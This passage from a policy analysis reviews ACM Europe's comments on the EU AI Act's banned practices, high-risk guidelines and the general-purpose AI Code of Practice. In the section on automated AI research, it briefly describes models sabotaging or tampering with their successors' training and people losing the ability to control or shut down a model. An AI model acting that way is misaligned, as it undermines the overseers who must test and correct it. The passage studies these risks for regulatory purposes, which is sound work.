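The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities apply only if a system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm. The committee wanted an explicit definition of "reasonably likely" and referred to its recommendation on the Code to classify the probability of a risk as high, medium or low. Such labels would help only if the Commission also said how to measure probability and which label triggers the ban, because "medium" is otherwise as open to argument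 as "reasonably likely".

The committee said that foreign disinformation campaigns using humanlike bots to destabilise a country meet every condition of the manipulation ban, as do deepfakes that exploit well-known people commercially without their permission. It then listed a deepfake of the actor Tom Hanks advertising a dental plan among the cases that needed clarification. The advertisement shows why deepfakes do not always qualify. It is deceptive and may lead people to buy a plan they would otherwise have ignored. But the ban requires significant harm to follow from that purchase, and a customer who gets a reasonable plan at a reasonable price may suffer none. The misuse of Hanks's face is a separate wrong that other laws may cover. The bots raise a similar difficulty, because a prosecutor would have to connect the damage to a country with harm to particular people or groups.

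Some of the committee's other examples fit the bans poorly, such as discriminatory hiring tools, which it offered as a case of exploiting vulnerabilities. A tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants harms them but doesn't distort their behaviour, which the ban requires, and the Act treats hiring software mainly as high-risk. The committee's example of machine learning that keeps children on a social network until they develop addictive or self-harming behaviour fits much better, because the harm comes through what the children themselves do.

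The most substantive of the remaining answers concerned crime prediction. The Act still allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The committee found it unclear how much control the human keeps, and asked the Commission to state that "support" must not have the character of a decision. It also wanted the system to report the statistical chance of error with every result. This would warn police officers against treating a score as a fact, but it would not guarantee much independence. An officer under pressure may follow the score anyway, and an error rate measured over thousands of people is a weak guide to whether the system is wrong about the person under investigation.

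In the same answer, the committee gave private companies that track people in public with facial recognition as an example of the banned practice, but tracking someone is different from predicting that they will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on real-time identification covers law enforcement, with three narrow exceptions, so it does not normally apply to such companies either. EU data protection law would be a more likely obstacle.

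The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) appeared two days later. The guidelines include many examples of practices inside and outside the bans, as the committee had requested. But the Commission had already announced in its survey that it would cover systems outside the scope of each ban, and it was collecting examples from all respondents. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the guidelines link the manipulation ban to preventing harmful AI-driven advertisements. The Hanks case would thus depend on how much harm the advertisement did. The guidelines are not binding, but Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, based its own overview, *Prohibited practices*, on them.

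The committee's examples of deepfakes concerned advertising and disinformation. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, has since added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

### The regression dispute in 2026

The Commission also had to write guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It held a first consultation in June and July 2025, followed by workshops in December, and opened a second one on a full draft on 19 May 2026. The deadline was 23 June, according to Woollacott's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, but the Commission later moved it to 23 July. Under the draft, a system must first count as an AI system before it can be high-risk, so the unsettled status of regression also leaves the classification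 of credit scoring unsettled.

In its answer, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, opposed suggestions to leave systems based on linear and logistic regression out of Annex III, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The group argued that such systems can seriously affect people in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions, which is essentially the argument Europe TPC made in 2024. It also objected to examples in the draft that implied human oversight could take a system out of the high-risk level, since people may rely too heavily on its recommendations.

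The software industry association BSA also treated use as the source of risk in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), but drew a different conclusion. It wanted a provider's contract terms to count when they rule out high-risk uses of a general-purpose system. A customer who ignored the terms and used the system for a high-risk purpose such as hiring would then be responsible for that use. This is reasonable where the provider cannot see what its customers do, but less convincing where it knows that many of them ignore the terms or where only the provider can correct a fault.

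None of this affects lenders or employers yet. The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, the date in the form that Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, completed in the first consultation. The Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. BSA asked the Commission to confirm that systems already on the market by the new Annex III date would come under the duties only if their design changed significantly afterwards. On that reading, a bank that introduced an ensemble of regressions in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties, even if the Commission or a court later decided that the ensemble was AI.

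## Comments on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into many products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through all those products. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. OpenAI's o3 is one such model, according to the drafters' statement in *AI Act Documents*.

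The Code of Practice details how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Providers can sign it and use it to show how they meet those duties, but signing is not conclusive evidence that they comply.

### Three drafts and two submissions

The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups and write the Code. Participants had two weeks, until 28 November 2024, to comment on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). The same team's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 19 December, with comments due on 15 January. A third draft followed in March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

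The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee sent twelve recommendations on 27 November. On 15 January, it sent a revised list of fourteen and reported that the second draft of the Code had integrated eight of the original twelve.

| No. | Request | Committee's verdict on the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover only providers, or bring deployers into the drafting | Not integrated |
| 2 | Grade risk by probability and impact, and mark duties as must, should or could | Not integrated |
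| 3 | Cover time series, tables and other data besides text and images | Integrated |
| 4 | Cover models that classify or predict numbers | Integrated |
| 5 | Standardise the information providers submit about each model | Integrated |
| 6 | Remove automated AI research from the systemic risks and qualify "long horizon planning" | Not integrated |
| 7 | Involve subject experts and make evaluations measurable, reproducible and auditable | Integrated |
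| 8 | Judge scientific rigour by a set of regularly checked metrics | Integrated |
| 9 | Work with the AI safety institutes | Integrated |
| 10 | Draw on existing cybersecurity frameworks and develop EU standards | Integrated |
| 11 | Write "release" in place of "deployment" | Not integrated |
| 12 | Match the response to an incident to the harm | Integrated |
| 13 | Create an incident register | New in January |
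| 14 | Require a plan for security breaches | New in January |

### Providers and deployers

The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee said its main concern was the Code's scope. The Code's title referred to providers, but many measures in the first draft depended on what deployers did with a model. The committee wanted the Commission to limit the text to developing and releasing models. If that proved too difficult, it wanted the Commission to openly widen the Code's scope and give deployers proper representation in the working groups. Otherwise, a hospital that builds a product on someone else's model might have to follow rules that no deployers had helped write.

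The second draft gave the committee more reason to object. Providers that only licensed their models to others would have had to make licensees evaluate the models inside their own systems, as rigorously as the providers themselves, allowing for the licensees' resources. Providers that lacked other information would also have used licences to make licensees share evidence of systemic risks. The drafters suggested a target of half of all licensees reporting usable evidence on the highest tiers of risk.

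The final chapter on safety and security has neither duty. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) limits the chapter to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must still consider the software, tools and computing power that others may combine with a model. This requirement seems unavoidable, because a model that can only describe a weakness in a computer network is less dangerous than the same model with tools to exploit it. The committee took the same view in its survey answers of December 2024.

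### Probability and severity

The committee also wanted the Commission to say what providers must, should or could do for models with systemic, high and minimal risk. The strictest set of duties would include everything in the lower ones. The committee argued that models outside the top class can also cause serious harm if their makers lack good practices. But the Act uses "high-risk" for systems, not models, so a list of duties for high-risk models would have had little legal basis. The final chapter has no such list, though one could still have been useful advice for smaller developers.

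The request to grade risk by probability and severity was more successful. Samwald and colleagues require providers to estimate both for each systemic risk, for example by rating a harm as unlikely but high in impact. The committee had proposed in January that the risk tiers themselves be based on frequency and severity, but in the final Code providers must define the tiers by what a model can do and may add estimates of risk.

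The committee borrowed its approach from banking, where it is a standard way to manage losses from fraud and errors. A bank with 2,000 card frauds a year, averaging €300 each, can expect to lose about €600,000 and can check that estimate a year later. Nobody has comparable records of biological attacks carried out with AI's help. If estimates of the yearly probability of such an attack range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the expected damage varies by a factor of 100. Testing whether a model gives working instructions is easier than predicting whether someone will follow them, so capabilities are probably the better basis for deciding when a provider must act.

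The committee also suggested calculating probability from metrics of how sustainable, accurate, fair and explainable a model is. These metrics would miss some of the worst risks, since an accurate and explainable model can still help someone make a weapon.

ACM may have had little influence on the wording about probability. The AI Act already defines risk in terms of probability and severity, and the first draft referred to that definition before the committee commented.

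### Evaluations and kinds of data

The committee asked for evaluations that are measurable, reproducible and auditable, and that involve both technical and non-technical experts. A test of whether a model helps people produce a pathogen would therefore need biologists as well as programmers, and a second team should be able to repeat it and get the same result.

The drafters asked what the gold standard for scientific rigour should be. The committee preferred a list of things to check regularly, such as whether others can verify the findings, whether evaluators declare competing interests, and whether they follow open data principles. But publishing the questions and answers from a test on biological weapons could help an attacker, and later models might learn the answers in training. The drafters warned of both problems in the second draft, which encouraged sharing but allowed limits on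 it.

The final requirements are close to what the committee wanted. Samwald and colleagues call for reproducible evaluations whose results hold outside the test setting, run by teams with both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. Providers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which allows some auditing. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

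The requests about other kinds of data had less effect. The committee thought the first draft dealt mainly with language and image models, and named time series and tables as omissions. The final chapter requires evaluation with whatever kinds of data are relevant to the risk. It gives text, images, audio, video and "further modalities" as examples, but doesn't name time series or tables. The omission probably makes little practical difference, because few models built for such data are likely to be large enough to fall under the chapter.

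### The dispute over automated AI research

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and development, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The committee asked twice for automated research to be removed from the list. It argued that faster AI development should not be seen as harmful to the European scientific community. It did not elaborate, but a small university group whose model could design and run experiments might test ideas that only large companies can afford to test today, including ideas for making AI safer.

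The committee's summary left out half of the drafters' reason. The drafters had written that a faster pace could lead to "unpredictable developments" in models with systemic risk, and in the second draft they connected this to people's ability to oversee and control powerful models. A model that is good at research can help build its successor, which may be better at research and help build the next model sooner, but people still need time to test each one.

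The final Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. For a company that produces a new model every six months, that is about a sixth of the cycle. If automated research cut the cycle to three weeks, the next model would be ready before tests on the previous one finished. The company could wait for the results, but it might fear that competitors would not. A model could also tamper with its successor's training. Samwald and colleagues require protection against sabotage by models.

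Measurements from 2024 and 2025 already supported the drafters' assumption that models can do some of this work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks were mostly in software, and METR measured their length by how long a skilled person would need. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time, and scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

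These results support both sides of the argument. Quick results on short research tasks would be valuable to small European laboratories, but the faster models improve at research, the less time people may have to check them. Neither result shows whether oversight can keep up. That uncertainty makes it hard to justify leaving automated research out of risk assessments altogether. The committee proposed no specific safeguard in its place, although it said in a footnote that human involvement should be a key consideration when judging whether a capability is dangerous.

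In the same recommendation, the committee objected to including "long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising" in the list of dangerous capabilities. It called the phrase generic and pointed out that companies commonly use machine learning for low-risk demand forecasting. But these rules would not apply to a supermarket's model for forecasting milk sales, because it is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because neither the phrase nor the final Code specifies how long a horizon, or what kind of plan, should cause concern.

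In January, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wrote that the drafters had not considered this recommendation and had made no further changes, but the second draft no longer listed automated research as a separate systemic risk. The drafters had moved it under "loss of human oversight", as an example of a capability that could contribute to that risk. They had also removed the word "dangerous" from the heading above the capabilities, though the committee still cited the old heading, and explained that a model with these capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk.

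The final Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Samwald and colleagues describe loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list models that create or improve other AI on their own among its possible causes. Automated research and long-horizon planning remain on the list of capabilities that may be sources of risk. A provider must define measurable tiers for loss of control and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also tell the AI Office how it has used the model to develop other models, and describe how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the next six months.

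This is a sensible compromise. The Code no longer treats faster research as a harm in itself, which was the committee's point, but providers have to consider whether it could lead to harm. It places no duties on a university that uses such a model in its own research.

### Release, incidents and breaches

In the AI Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system in their work. The first draft used "deployment" for a provider's decision to make its model available, and the committee suggested "release" to avoid confusion. For example, a company releases a model when it offers it for download, and a hospital deploys a system when it uses a triage tool built on that model. If the Code used one word for both, it could be unclear who has to stop when a risk is too high. The second draft kept "deployment", but the final chapter resolves the ambiguity by mostly using the Act's phrase, "making available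 on the market".

In January, the committee proposed an incident register that would record known violations, including copyright and security violations, and how they were resolved. It suggested keeping the records for a period such as five years. It left the drafters to decide whether the Commission or each company would run the register, and who would keep it up to date. The final chapter requires providers to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. It does not create a shared register, and the duty is narrower, since many copyright violations would not be serious incidents.

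Providers must also send the AI Office a first report by a deadline that depends on the harm. They have two days after learning of their model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The committee had asked for responses in proportion to the type of "capital" affected, meaning human, natural, social, manufactured or financial resources. The drafters did not use these categories, but they required providers to devote resources in line with an incident's severity.

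Finally, the committee asked for a plan to handle security breaches. The second draft listed basic precautions such as strong passwords, email filtering and software updates. Samwald and colleagues added a security team that monitors alerts, responds to breaches and handles recovery. This is close to the request, but it is also ordinary practice in computer security, so the drafters could easily have added it without ACM's advice.

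### ACM's account of its influence

Two weeks after the final Code appeared, ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that the Code had incorporated "several" of the committee's recommendations. It listed areas the recommendations had covered, including scope, risk definitions, kinds of data and AI safety organisations. It did not repeat the January count or mention automated research.

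"Several" is a fair description of the overlap and more accurate than the January count. Some of the eight recommendations that the committee counted as integrated are barely reflected in the final chapter. For instance, the committee had named four sets of cybersecurity guidance, including the MITRE and OWASP frameworks, which catalogue ways to attack computer systems, but the final chapter names none of the four. Conversely, the drafters largely resolved the problem with "deployment" and partly accepted the objection to automated research, both of which the committee had counted as failures.

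It is unclear whether ACM caused any of these changes. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft alone. Several of the committee's recommendations answered questions the drafters had asked in that draft, such as which cybersecurity standards to apply and which organisations could help companies share evaluations, so the drafters would probably have added something on these subjects anyway. The first draft also already mentioned AI safety institutes in its drafting principles and "novel and combined modalities" among the factors affecting risk.

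### The scientific panel

On 15 November 2024, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee also commented on the Commission's draft rules for a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office and national authorities. If the panel sends the Commission a qualified alert about a model, the Commission can place that model in the top class, which carries extra duties for systemic risk, even if its training fell below the threshold. Signatories of the Code must also take account of relevant information from the panel when they identify risks.

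The committee asked the Commission to describe the panel's work in more detail before fixing the number of experts, since the number needed depends on how many subjects they must cover. It also wanted the Commission to consider expertise in ethics, law, behavioural science and the social and economic effects of AI. These fields are relevant to the panel's task because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which computer scientists alone are not well placed to judge.

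The draft rules allowed at most three experts from each member state. The committee thought the need for rare expertise might sometimes have to override this limit. The limit would still allow 81 experts from the 27 member states, so the panel would be unlikely to run short of people, but it could lack a particular skill, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, if most specialists worked in one or two countries. But the limit also prevents a few countries with large AI research communities from dominating a body whose alerts can lead to new duties for companies across the EU.
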